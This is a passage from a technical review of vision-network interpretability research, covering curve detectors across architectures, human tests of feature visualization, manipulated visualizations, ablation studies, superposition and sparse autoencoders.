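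The live recordings support the two-part structure, but the tests with birds and stripes were run only on the model. The mouse neurons also only partly resemble the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. The smooth side of a detector responds to broad variation at almost any angle, whereas the corresponding part of the mouse neuron requires a specific pattern. So it seems safer to say that mice and networks use a similar cue than that they have the same detector. Neuroscientists had also described curve-selective cells in animals before anyone found them in networks.

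### Curves in a vision transformer

All the artificial networks discussed so far are convolutional, but many newer vision models are not. A vision transformer, for example, cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and combines information across patches at every layer. If curve detectors were a by-product of convolution, a transformer shouldn't have them.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that one family, curve features, also appears in a vision transformer. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on three transformers: one trained with labels, one trained on images alone (DINOv2), and one trained to match images with captions (CLIP). They labelled about 6,600 of the features by hand and found curve features in the second layer of the transformer trained with labels. They tested these as the Circuits team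 had tested InceptionV1, by drawing curves at many angles and curvatures and recording each feature's strongest response at each angle. Each feature preferred a particular angle, and together the features covered the full range of angles.

This is a much more direct test than correlation because it tests for curves specifically. It is narrower than the original tests, though, because keeping only the strongest response at each angle shows little about what else excites a feature. The curve detectors here are also directions found by an autoencoder, not single units, so a catalogue with one entry per unit might have missed them. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 non-specialists found the autoencoder's features easier to interpret than the transformer's units at every layer.

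The transformer's early layers also differ from InceptionV1's in ways that follow from its design. One feature detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lies within a single patch. Other features respond to a certain row, column or patch of the image. A transformer directly receives each patch's position as input, while a convolutional unit applies the same weights everywhere and does not. Some families can therefore depend on the architecture, even if curves do not.

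Comparable tests on recent convolutional networks are hard to find, and the transformer study's detailed tests covered only curves and positions. Universality in the early layers is therefore well supported for two families in older convolutional networks and for curves in at least one transformer. Nobody seems to have looked as carefully for most of the other early families in other networks. Families that depend on simple properties of photographs, such as lines and colour contrast, probably recur as well. The case is weaker for oriented fur, which the team suspected was specific to ImageNet.

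### Matching whole networks

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) instead looks for any units that different models share, without naming a feature in advance. The researchers compared eight models, including ResNets, transformers and image generators. They ran 1,600 generated images through the models and calculated the correlation between every pair of units across images and positions within each image. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches, then merged the pairs into groups across models. This typically produced about 50 shared concepts for a set of images. For photographs of tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed with, the concepts included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, and contours, shading and skin tone.

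Because one of the matched models was always a generator, the researchers could make new images that excite a matched pair. One concept might have looked like "hat" in the original images, but the new ones showed it was the colour red. This check partly answers the objection about fur and dogs, if someone applies it to each match.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the matching to vision transformers with up to 5 billion parameters and required each unit to be the other's single best match. As the number of units $x$ grows, the number of matches $R$ follows a power law:

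$$R=c\,x^{\alpha},\qquad 0.5\lesssim\alpha\lesssim 0.7$$

The models range from about 40,000 to 600,000 units. With $\alpha=0.6$, a 15-fold increase in units raises the number of matches about fivefold, so the matched share of all units falls to roughly a third of what it was. Untrained networks produced only a marginal number of matches and no trend, which rules out the simple explanation that larger networks produce more matches by chance. The researchers did not check whether the matched units belong to families such as curves. If the trend holds, a table of shared units would grow as larger models were added, but it would cover a smaller share of each model's units.

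### Snouts, heads and other late features

Many of the concepts in these comparisons are objects and parts like those in InceptionV1's later layers. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained a single autoencoder on the activity of three transformers at once. Some of its concepts were active in one model, some in two, and some in all three. A concept for snouts was shared. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 models by describing each one's representation of objects with 50 dimensions, because a unit in one model has no standard counterpart in another. Some dimensions recurred across models, and these also predicted activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, and people's judgements of which objects are similar.

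Networks can evidently share late features without being trained on the same labels. Two of the training methods in *Rosetta Neurons* used ImageNet's photographs without its labels, and CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web. But the images used for matching came largely from ImageNet's classes or from narrower sets such as cats and horses, and matching can only reveal features for concepts that appear in those images. If most of the images show dogs, two models with good dog features will match on them, but features for streets or furniture may go unnoticed.

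Universality in late layers is also limited, because the training photographs and the task strongly affect which objects get their own units, as the retrained AlexNets showed. None of these comparisons tested for InceptionV1's finer late families, such as heads facing left and heads facing right, or for the mirrored pathways that connect them. An entry for a late unit is therefore a reasonable guide to the kinds of object that units in a similarly trained network will detect, but not to that network's particular units or circuits.

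## Do the pictures tell people what a unit does?

Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict how it will respond to a new photograph. If catalogue pictures explain units well, people who have looked at the pictures should make better predictions. Researchers in Tübingen, Germany, began testing this in 2020 with InceptionV1 and pictures made by the 2017 method.

### Choosing between two photographs

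In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed each participant nine reference images that strongly excite a unit and nine that push its value as low as possible. The reference images were either all synthetic or all real photographs. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one that strongly excites the unit and one that strongly lowers its value. The participant had to pick the exciting one and then learned the right answer.

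In the first experiment, ten participants averaged 82 per cent correct with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without any reference images, they scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and did not expect them to work better than the synthetic images. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

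The gap is larger than it looks, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose that a participant knows the answer in a fraction $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest. The accuracy $p$ is then:

$$p=k+\frac{1-k}{2}\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=2p-1$$

On this crude model, participants knew the answer in 64 per cent of the trials with synthetic images and 84 per cent with photographs.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied how many reference images people saw. The table also includes a later experiment with a different task.

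| Task and reference images | Synthetic | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a photograph, 9 exciting and 9 opposite images (first experiment) | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| The same (second experiment) | 72% | 91% | Not reported |
| Choose a photograph, 1 exciting image | 64% | 73% | Not reported |
| Choose between two covered copies, 9 exciting images | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. The researchers also compared random units with units that the 2017 appendix presents as especially interpretable. Participants were slightly more accurate on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mild evidence in the catalogues' favour, since critics had suspected that the published examples were much clearer than the rest. But with only ten participants, the experiment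 could easily have missed a modest difference.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this task because participants have to classify photographs. If the reference images and one of the new photographs all show dogs, a participant can match them without knowing whether the unit responds to fur, snouts or the grass underneath. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to understand how networks handle natural images, so this is the right test. That is a good defence of using photographs to predict which images will excite a unit, but it doesn't show that people know what in those images excites it, which synthetic pictures are supposed to reveal.

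### Covering part of a photograph

The same group tested this next in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They took photographs that strongly excite an InceptionV1 unit and made two copies of each. A plain square, 90 pixels wide, covered part of each copy, about 16 per cent of a standard input image. In one copy, they placed the square where it lowered the unit's response most, and in the other, where the response stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

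If a unit responds to snouts, for example, one copy might hide a dog's snout and the other might hide a corner of the lawn. Photographs of whole dogs would leave a participant unsure which part matters, while a good synthetic picture would show a snout. Synthetic pictures should therefore have a clear advantage in this task.

The researchers recruited 50 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, for each of five conditions. Participants saw synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, or no reference images. Accuracy was 67 per cent with synthetic images, between 66 and 67 per cent with the other references, and 60 per cent with none. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others.

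*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. The synthetic pictures raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points in the first task but only 7 in this one.

Two simple rules that don't depend on the unit did almost as well as people with reference pictures. One is to choose the copy that hides less of the main object, and the other is to choose the copy whose square covers the less varied patch. Each is right about 63 per cent of the time. This also explains how people could beat chance without reference pictures, since a plain patch of sky rarely excites a unit.

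The two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better, so careless participants do not explain the low scores. But the task was harder for some units than others, and people tended to do better when the two copies differed more in how strongly they excited the unit. If a unit responds to fur across a whole dog, covering one square may make little difference wherever the square goes, so a low score on such a trial is weak evidence of the picture's quality. The comparison between synthetic images and photographs is more informative than the scores themselves, because both groups faced the same trials.

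Participants in these experiments typically spent four to nine seconds on each trial, whereas a cataloguer might spend several minutes on a unit and also look at its weights. Synthetic pictures may help more when someone has time to study them, but the experiments provide no evidence of this.

### Newer networks and weaker responses

People had refined the picture-making method mainly on InceptionV1, so it was possible that newer networks would be easier to understand. Larger networks have more units, so each unit might not have to combine several features. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested nine networks, from InceptionV1 (6.8 million weights) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). The nine included two vision transformers and two networks trained on 400 million captioned images from the web.

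Participants chose between two photographs, as in the original task. The researchers selected 84 units at random from each network and collected 30 answers per unit for each kind of reference image. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80 per cent for every network. Synthetic images were less helpful in every network where the researchers tested them. They did not test them on the transformers because they found no sound way to make the images for those networks.

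To make the comparison fair, they tuned the synthetic images separately for each unit, because the settings that worked for InceptionV1 did not transfer well to other networks. They used a program to find the strongest diversity term that still produced images that activated the unit at least as much as the best photograph. Synthetic images helped more in a ResNet trained to resist adversarial examples than in an ordinary ResNet, but photographs were still better.

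None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the transformers and ConvNeXt did slightly worse, though most of the differences between networks were too small to be statistically significant. There was no sign that scale had made individual units easier to understand.

The most damaging result for both kinds of picture came when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder in two ResNets. In the standard task, the two new photographs come from the extreme ends of the unit's responses. The harder version used less extreme photographs. For the first step, they took the exciting photograph from the 99th percentile, where only one photograph in a hundred produces a stronger response. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic images.

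One possible explanation is that a unit might respond to one thing at the extreme and something else at the 99th percentile. The distribution of responses had no separate peak to suggest this, although the content of the images could still change gradually along a smooth distribution. The researchers did not run the harder version on InceptionV1, so the result may not hold as strongly there. In mixed3b:379, at least, Cammarata's 800 labels separated well across the whole range of activation. But he had studied curve detectors for months, while someone who opens an ordinary catalogue entry sees only the extreme images.

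### Scoring units without people

The 2023 researchers estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost around $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two images look to people.

Let $E^+$ be the reference photographs that excite the unit and $E^-$ the ones that do the opposite. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the two new photographs, and let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a new photograph and a set of references. The program's probability of choosing correctly is:

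$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and the constant $\alpha$ controls how confident the program is. Suppose that $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the exciting references and 0.3 to the others, while $q^-$ has a similarity of 0.4 to both. The sum in the brackets is 0.3, which is positive, so the program favours the correct answer. A unit's score is the average probability over 20 such trials.

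These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the scores from human participants, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the program to predict which units in InceptionV1 and a ResNet would be easiest and hardest for people. A new group of 236 participants did best on the units predicted to be easiest, worst on those predicted to be hardest, and in between on randomly chosen units.

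The program then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and InceptionV1 had the highest average. The averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, but more accurate classifiers tended to have lower averages. The catalogues therefore describe an unusually favourable network, and their readers may expect pictures to explain more about a newer model's units than they do.

The program measures only whether a unit's extreme photographs look alike, so a unit can score high without being useful or easy to name. In a ResNet that Zimmermann and colleagues trained from scratch, the average score was above chance before training began, apparently because many of the random units depended on colour. It peaked after one pass through the training photographs, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that training replaces simple detectors, such as those for colours, with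 more complex ones.

The main results also use photographs as references, so they measure how clear a unit is to someone looking at its dataset examples and are weaker evidence about the synthetic pictures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) adds separate automatic measures of whether a set of examples has a clear common theme and whether it has several distinct themes. These would help with units like mixed4e:55, whose photographs could each be easy to recognize without having anything in common.

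### Making a network show the wrong picture

The experiments above used pictures from ordinary networks. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found two ways to alter a network so that its pictures have nothing to do with how it handles photographs.

The first uses a small circuit. Take an InceptionV1 output unit that responds to feathers, with response $F$, and another that responds to donuts, with response $D$. Add a classifier $E$ that looks at the input and gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualization. This is an easy distinction, because the synthetic images start as noise and never come to look like ordinary photographs. The circuit then computes a new unit $A$, using a very large constant $k$:

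$$B=\max(0,\;D-kE)\qquad C=\max\big(0,\;F-k(1-E)\big)\qquad A=B+C$$

Suppose $k$ is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives $F=8$ and $D=1$. For the photograph $E=1$, so $B$ is zero and $C$ is 8, and the new unit responds exactly as the feather unit did. During feature visualization $E=0$, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$. Gradient ascent on $A$ therefore produces an image of a donut, although the unit does not respond to donuts in photographs.

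Geirhos and colleagues added a copy of this circuit for every output unit, which let them shuffle the pictures across the whole layer. They could also replace the donut unit with a filter for a fixed pattern, and made units whose picture was the Mona Lisa. Altering the pictures of every output unit reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. The loss came from the classifier, which was wrong 0.5 per cent of the time.

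The second method needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that feature visualization usually excites a unit far more than any photograph does. The researchers added an extra term to each unit in one layer of a ResNet, with a constant so negative that the term was zero for every training photograph. Only the much stronger activity during feature visualization could switch the term on, and the term then steered the image towards a picture they had chosen. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

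Nobody has reason to suspect that InceptionV1 contains such a trick, and the researchers say the scenario may rarely be plausible. The trick matters more for audits, where a company might want to hide something about its network from a regulator who relies on these pictures. The second method is more relevant to the catalogues because it exploits a gap that ordinary networks also have. No photograph in the training set excites a unit as strongly as its synthetic picture does, so training has little direct influence on which images excite the unit that strongly.

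### Do ordinary networks process the pictures normally?

To see whether this gap matters in an unaltered network, Geirhos and colleagues made synthetic pictures for InceptionV1's output units, the only units whose correct label is known in advance. A good picture for "cat" should excite many of the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat.

For each layer, the researchers measured how similar the pattern of activity was for two inputs, using a correlation between the ranks of the units' responses. Let $\rho_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes, and $\rho_{\text{pic}}$ the average between a class's synthetic picture and its photographs. They rescaled the result so that 1 means as similar as two cat photographs and 0 means as similar as a cat photograph and a pizza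 photograph:

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{pic}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

Through the first two thirds of the network, the result was close to 0, meaning that a synthetic cat was about as similar to real cats as real pizzas were. The similarity rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that a synthetic picture may have different colours and edges from a photograph, but argue that it should at least produce similar activations in the middle layers, which detect parts of objects.

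That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Two photographs of cats may also share sofas, carpets and indoor light. A picture that shows only what activates the "cat" unit would leave those things out, which would lower its score. The rank correlation also counts every unit in a layer, including many that hardly affect the "cat" score. A better test might compare only the units that contribute most to the output. Even so, a score near zero is surprisingly low if the middle layers detect snouts and fur in the picture as they do in a photograph.

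The test also covers only output units. A picture for a unit in mixed3b passes through far fewer layers to reach it, and the network might process it in much the same way as a photograph. Researchers can't test hidden units in quite the same way, because no labelled set of photographs shows exactly what each one is supposed to detect, but they could still compare a hidden unit's synthetic picture with the photographs that activate it most strongly.

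### What the theorem proves

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether better pictures could solve the problem. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that gives every possible image a value between 0 and 1. They assume that feature visualization works perfectly and finds the images with the lowest and highest values, along with the values themselves:

$$\Phi(f)=(x_{\min},\;x_{\max},\;f_{\min},\;f_{\max})$$

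A reader then uses some rule to predict $f(x)$ for other images. One rule is to always predict the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. This requires only those two values, not the pictures, and the prediction is never wrong by more than $(f_{\max}-f_{\min})/2$.

The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller error than the midpoint rule if the reader knows only that $f$ is a neural network. For any unit and any rule, there is another possible unit with the same two extreme images and values on which the rule's worst error is at least as large as the midpoint rule's. A second theorem shows that the reader can't even be sure whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

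A single-pixel image shows why. Let $x$ be the pixel's brightness, and suppose the unit has its lowest value, 0, at $x=0$ and its highest value, 1, at $x=1$. One possible unit rises slowly to 0.01 at $x=0.5$ and then steeply near $x=1$. Another rises quickly to 0.99 at $x=0.5$ and then levels off. Both units have the same extremes, so a reader who sees only those has to make the same prediction for both. At $x=0.5$, any prediction will be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them.

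Knowing more about the unit helps surprisingly little. Both theorems also apply to functions that always rise when any pixel gets brighter. Even a weighted sum of several pixels can't be predicted from its extremes. In the image that gives the highest value, the pixels with positive weights are as bright as possible, so the image shows which weights are positive but not how large they are. The researchers could guarantee exact predictions for only two of the types of function they considered, constant functions and straight lines with one input.

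The theorem describes what can be guaranteed in the worst case. People can still predict real units quite well on ordinary photographs, as they did in the first experiments, because neither the units nor the photographs are arbitrary. The theorem also applies beyond synthetic pictures, since an arbitrary function's responses to a thousand photographs would not determine its response to the next one. A catalogue therefore needs some other reason to think a unit behaves consistently between its extremes, such as the unit's weights or a sample of its weaker responses.

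### The picture as a variable name

The taxonomy team anticipated part of this criticism when they compared a unit's picture to a variable name. A variable called "total" gives a programmer a useful hint about its contents, but the programmer still has to read the code to find out what the code adds up.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects a picture to describe a unit fully. It fits the taxonomy especially well because the taxonomy also provides the weights. But a name can still mislead, and people may trust a vivid picture more than a number that obviously explains nothing.

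The experiment with a single reference image comes closest to testing whether a picture can serve as a unit's name. People did better with a photograph than with a synthetic picture, which suggests that a photograph would make a somewhat better label. Synthetic pictures have other advantages for the taxonomy, such as showing the angle of a curve without also showing the clock it belongs to, but the experiment did not test whether readers can tell units in the same family apart.

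Another defence of the catalogues is that they used pictures alongside other evidence, as *Feature Visualization* did for the fur unit. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using synthetic pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other methods. They add that researchers have since found ways to manipulate dataset examples too.

In the occlusion experiment, the group that saw five photographs and four synthetic images predicted no better than the groups that saw only one kind. This counts against the taxonomy team's view that the two together are often sufficient, at least for someone who has only a few seconds to look. None of the human experiments tested what people can predict from weights or drawn stimuli, which provide a different kind of evidence.

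The results most directly weaken the 2017 claim that synthetic pictures separate what causes a response from what merely appears alongside it. The pictures may do this for particular units, such as the ones whose photographs suggested baseballs and whose pictures suggested stripes, but across the units in the occlusion experiment they did it no better than photographs. The results also make the appendix's captions less certain when a short phrase such as "dog snouts" rests mainly on a picture, because nobody has checked most of those units by covering or removing the snout.

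The results cast much less doubt on the best-tested names. Only one of the seven arguments for curve detectors depends on feature visualization of the units themselves, and both weights and drawn patterns support the high-low frequency family. For ordinary entries, the pictures are still a reasonable place to start, but photographs from the middle of a unit's activation range are more useful for learning how it handles a typical photograph.

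## Is a single neuron the right thing to catalogue?

A catalogue with one entry per unit assumes that units are the right parts of a network to describe. But the next layer adds up the weighted responses of many units, so it can pick out any direction in the layer. If $h_k$ is the response of unit $k$ at some position, the response along a direction $v$ is:

$$\langle h,v\rangle=\sum_k v_k\,h_k$$

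A single unit is the direction in which one $v_k$ is 1 and the others are 0. Layer mixed4c has 512 units and infinitely many directions, so a catalogue of its units makes sense only if they are special in some way.

### Units against random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that meaning is in a layer as a whole and not in its individual neurons. They collected the photographs that most excited single neurons in an AlexNet, then did the same for randomly chosen directions. The photographs for each direction seemed to have something in common, just as those for each neuron did. A network trained on handwritten digits gave the same result, with one random direction responding to digits with a loop at the lower left.

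Their evidence was a set of pictures that they judged by eye, without counting how often units and random directions looked meaningful. The test may also have been too easy to pass, because the few photographs with the highest response along almost any direction probably produce similar activity in the layer and so tend to look alike.

In 2017 Bau and colleagues made the comparison with Network Dissection, their program for naming units. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet and applied a random rotation, which replaces the units with 256 new directions at right angles to one another. The rotated layer contains exactly the same information. If $f(x)$ is the original layer, $Q$ the rotation and $g$ the rest of the network, the later layers can simply undo the rotation:

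$$r=Q f(x)\qquad\qquad g(Q^{\top} r)=g(f(x))$$

A layer with only two units shows what a rotation does to their names. Suppose that one unit responds to dogs with strength $d$ and the other to cars with strength $c$. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the new responses are:

$$r_1=\frac{d+c}{\sqrt2}\qquad\qquad r_2=\frac{c-d}{\sqrt2}$$

A dog with $d=1$ gives 0.71 and −0.71, and a car with $c=1$ gives 0.71 and 0.71. The two numbers together still distinguish dogs from cars, and $r_2$ is still a usable car detector. But neither number is highest for dogs alone, so the layer no longer has a dog detector.

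After the rotation, the program matched 80 per cent fewer concepts. If units were no more meaningful than other directions, the number should have stayed about the same. Smaller rotations had smaller effects. Zhou and colleagues later applied ten rotations to each of two more AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on a larger set of scenes, and the number of concepts fell substantially in both.

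They also retrained the last layers of a scene classifier to check whether a network can learn from a rotated layer. Accuracy rose from 50.3 to 51.9 per cent with the original units and to 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones. Good classification therefore does not require units that match concepts. Ordinary training produced such units anyway, perhaps because the network sets negative values to zero separately for each unit, which treats the units differently from other directions.

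The results from 2013 and 2017 conflict less than they seem to, because Szegedy and colleagues had looked only at the top photographs in 2013. In the rotated AlexNet, the top photographs for one direction consistently showed heads, but across the whole collection that direction overlapped less with the labelled heads than the best single unit did. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than units.

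However, a random direction is a weak baseline. In a layer of 256 units, its weights have a typical size of 1/16, so it mixes small contributions from almost every unit. The rotation experiment shows that units are much better than average directions, but it does not show whether some carefully chosen directions are better than units.

### What happens when a unit is removed

A unit may have an accurate label and still contribute little to the network's answers. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Ari Morcos and colleagues removed units and measured how much the network's accuracy fell. They found that a unit's preference for one class poorly predicted its importance, and warned that studying highly selective units could be misleading.

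Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed this result for overall accuracy but found that removing one unit can sharply lower accuracy on single classes. They removed a unit by setting its weights and constant to zero, then tested the network on photographs it had not trained on. Removing a unit that responds to beds from a scene-trained AlexNet lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

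These losses barely show in overall accuracy, which is averaged over 365 classes. If accuracy on one class falls by 23 points and nothing else changes, the average falls by 23/365, or 0.06 points. In the last convolutional layer, no unit lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but more than half lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points.

Choosing the worst of 365 classes exaggerates a unit's effect, since with only 200 test photographs per class, some classes will lose a few points of accuracy by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions from the same layer, which hurt the worst-affected classes less than removing units did. The classes a unit affected most were also plausible given what it detected. In an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, for example, removing a wheel unit most affected classes in which wheels are an important part of the object.

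They measured a unit's selectivity for a class by comparing its average response to photographs of that class, $\bar a_c$, with its average response to all others, $\bar a_{\neg c}$:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\bar a_c-\bar a_{\neg c}}{\bar a_c+\bar a_{\neg c}}$$

A value of 1 means the unit responds only to that class. More selective units tended to affect overall accuracy less and their worst-affected class more, as one would expect if they were specialised. Units that matched a labelled concept well also mattered to particular classes, but the relationship was weaker, presumably because a concept such as "bed" helps with several kinds of room.

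A unit's label can also help to predict what the unit is used for. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks, using each unit's overlap with labelled concepts to predict which class's accuracy would fall most if the unit were removed. The classifier was right for 39 per cent of the units in two other networks, far better than guessing among 365 classes.

These experiments are good evidence that named units contribute to classification, but recognizing a class depends on more than one of them. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. The entry for the bed unit therefore describes only part of how the network recognizes a bedroom, and the rest is spread across other entries.

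### How a car signal gets into dog units

The unit mixed4c:447 detects cars, responding to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. The next layer, mixed4d, could have had a car detector of its own, but mixed4c:447 instead feeds several dog units there, which is a clear example of one feature spread over several units.

Olah and colleagues' explanation, superposition, would let a layer hold more features than it has units, as long as the features that share units seldom occur together. A small example shows how later layers could separate them again. Suppose that a layer has two units and has to represent three things: floppy-eared dogs ($f$), pointed-eared dogs ($p$) and cars ($c$). It gives each kind of dog one unit and spreads cars over both:

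$$u_1=f+c\qquad\qquad u_2=p+c$$

The next layer can recover all three with ordinary weights and constants:

$$\hat f=\max(0,\,u_1-u_2)\qquad \hat p=\max(0,\,u_2-u_1)\qquad \hat c=\max(0,\,u_1+u_2-1)$$

| At one position in the image | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Floppy-eared dog | Pointed-eared dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy-eared dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pointed-eared dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
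| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both kinds of dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Floppy-eared dog and car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The first three rows are correct. In the fourth, the next layer detects a car where there are two dogs, and in the fifth it computes twice the correct strength for the car. The arrangement uses one fewer unit, which is worthwhile despite these errors if such combinations are rare.

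A catalogue of this layer's neurons would show floppy-eared dogs and cars in its entry for $u_1$, with no sensible name for the pair. It would have no entry for cars alone, although the layer represents them.

A real layer has room for many more features. Mixed4d has 528 units, so at most 528 directions can be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so. The cosine between two random directions in that layer is typically about 0.04, so features along them would interfere very little.

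The weights from mixed4c:447 are good evidence that the car signal spreads. The claim that spreading saves units has less support, because the essay does not trace how later layers recover cars from the dog units. If no later layer did, the network would lose information about cars instead of saving units.

Even if superposition is the right explanation, directions may not be perfect replacements for units. Black and colleagues point out that when a network uses nonlinear steps to suppress interference, making a pattern of activity stronger or weaker can switch later units on or off. In the small example, a floppy-eared dog of strength 1 gives no car response, but one of strength 3 gives $u_1=3$ and $u_2=0$, so $\hat c=2$ and the next layer detects a car, even though the direction is the same. A car of strength 0.4 goes undetected because its total of 0.8 is too weak to overcome the constant.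 A label for a direction would therefore also have to include the strengths at which it applies.

### Other reasons for mixed units

Mixed units can also arise without superposition. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to a scene-trained AlexNet, its units matched significantly fewer concepts, although its accuracy rose slightly. They suspected that batch normalization makes it easier for training to rotate a layer, which would mix concepts much as their random rotation did. This may explain some mixed units in newer networks, but it can't explain mixed4e:55, the unit for cats and cars, because the InceptionV1 of the Distill catalogues does not use batch normalization.

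Dropout can have a similar effect. This training method switches off random units at each step, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. In their 2018 ablation study, Zhou and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet. Information about each class became more spread out, and fewer units matched a concept. InceptionV1's original design applies dropout to the averaged responses of mixed5b, which may be one reason that layer's pictures are so hard to read. But this is a guess, because dropout in other places can act differently. Removing it from the last few layers of an AlexNet left fewer object detectors.

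If mixing comes from a shortage of units, wider layers should have purer units. Zhou and colleagues' longer account of Network Dissection partly supports this. They tripled the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet from 256 to 768 units, and the layer matched many more distinct concepts while the network's accuracy stayed about the same. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. They suggested that the network may have reached the limit of what it could separate, or that more concepts may not have helped with the task.

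Gupta and Kumar also suggest that noise during training and penalties on large values could produce mixed units, even in a layer with plenty of space. For this they cite only a 1995 paper about training with noise, so the claim needs better support.

A catalogue entry for a single unit works only if training happens to align a concept with that unit. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* acknowledges that its method relies on such units emerging, and describes training networks to have more of them as an open problem.

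### What sparse autoencoders found

If superposition hides features, researchers need a way to find the right directions without knowing in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does this by rewriting the layer's activity $x$ as a sum of learned directions $d_i$, each with a strength $f_i(x)$ that is never negative:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

In the usual version, training reduces the error in this approximation plus a penalty on the total strength:

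$$\Big\lVert x-b-\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The penalty favours separate features. In the example with two dogs and a car, a car gives the activity (1, 1). The autoencoder could describe it as two dogs, each of strength 1, for a total of 2. Or it could learn a third direction halfway between the units and describe the car with a single strength of $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. The second description has a lower penalty, so if cars are common enough in the photographs, training will tend to find the car feature. The autoencoder would then also describe a real pair of dogs as a car, because the two cases produce identical activity.

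Gorton trained autoencoders on the five layers of the taxonomy, using one branch each of mixed3a and mixed3b and all of the earlier three layers. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as units, about 2,900 in total. Some of the curve features she found closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to angles between those of the known detectors. She tested the features with drawn curves, as the Circuits team had done, which gives better evidence that curves excite them than a picture alone would.

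Looking only at individual units therefore left even the most carefully studied family in InceptionV1 incomplete, because the layer also contained curve detectors that did not correspond to any single unit.

The autoencoder also split units that had been hard to name, such as conv2d1:44. The double-curve unit mixed3b:359 is a less clear case, because a double-curve feature remained alongside the two single-curve ones. Gorton suspected that this feature was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty $\lambda$. The double-curve feature's strongest response fell, while those of the single-curve features rose. This fits her suspicion, but it also shows that $\lambda$ influences which features appear. The experiment includes no independent test of which setting describes the network best. The paper also does not show what share of the features are easy to interpret.

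*Uncovering Branch specialization* (2025) continued with the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. It used a version of the autoencoder that keeps only the 32 strongest features at each position and sets the rest to zero. This removes the need for a penalty and leaves fewer "dead" features that never respond. Dead features can be a serious problem. In one autoencoder trained on a language model, only 12 million of 34 million features ever became active.

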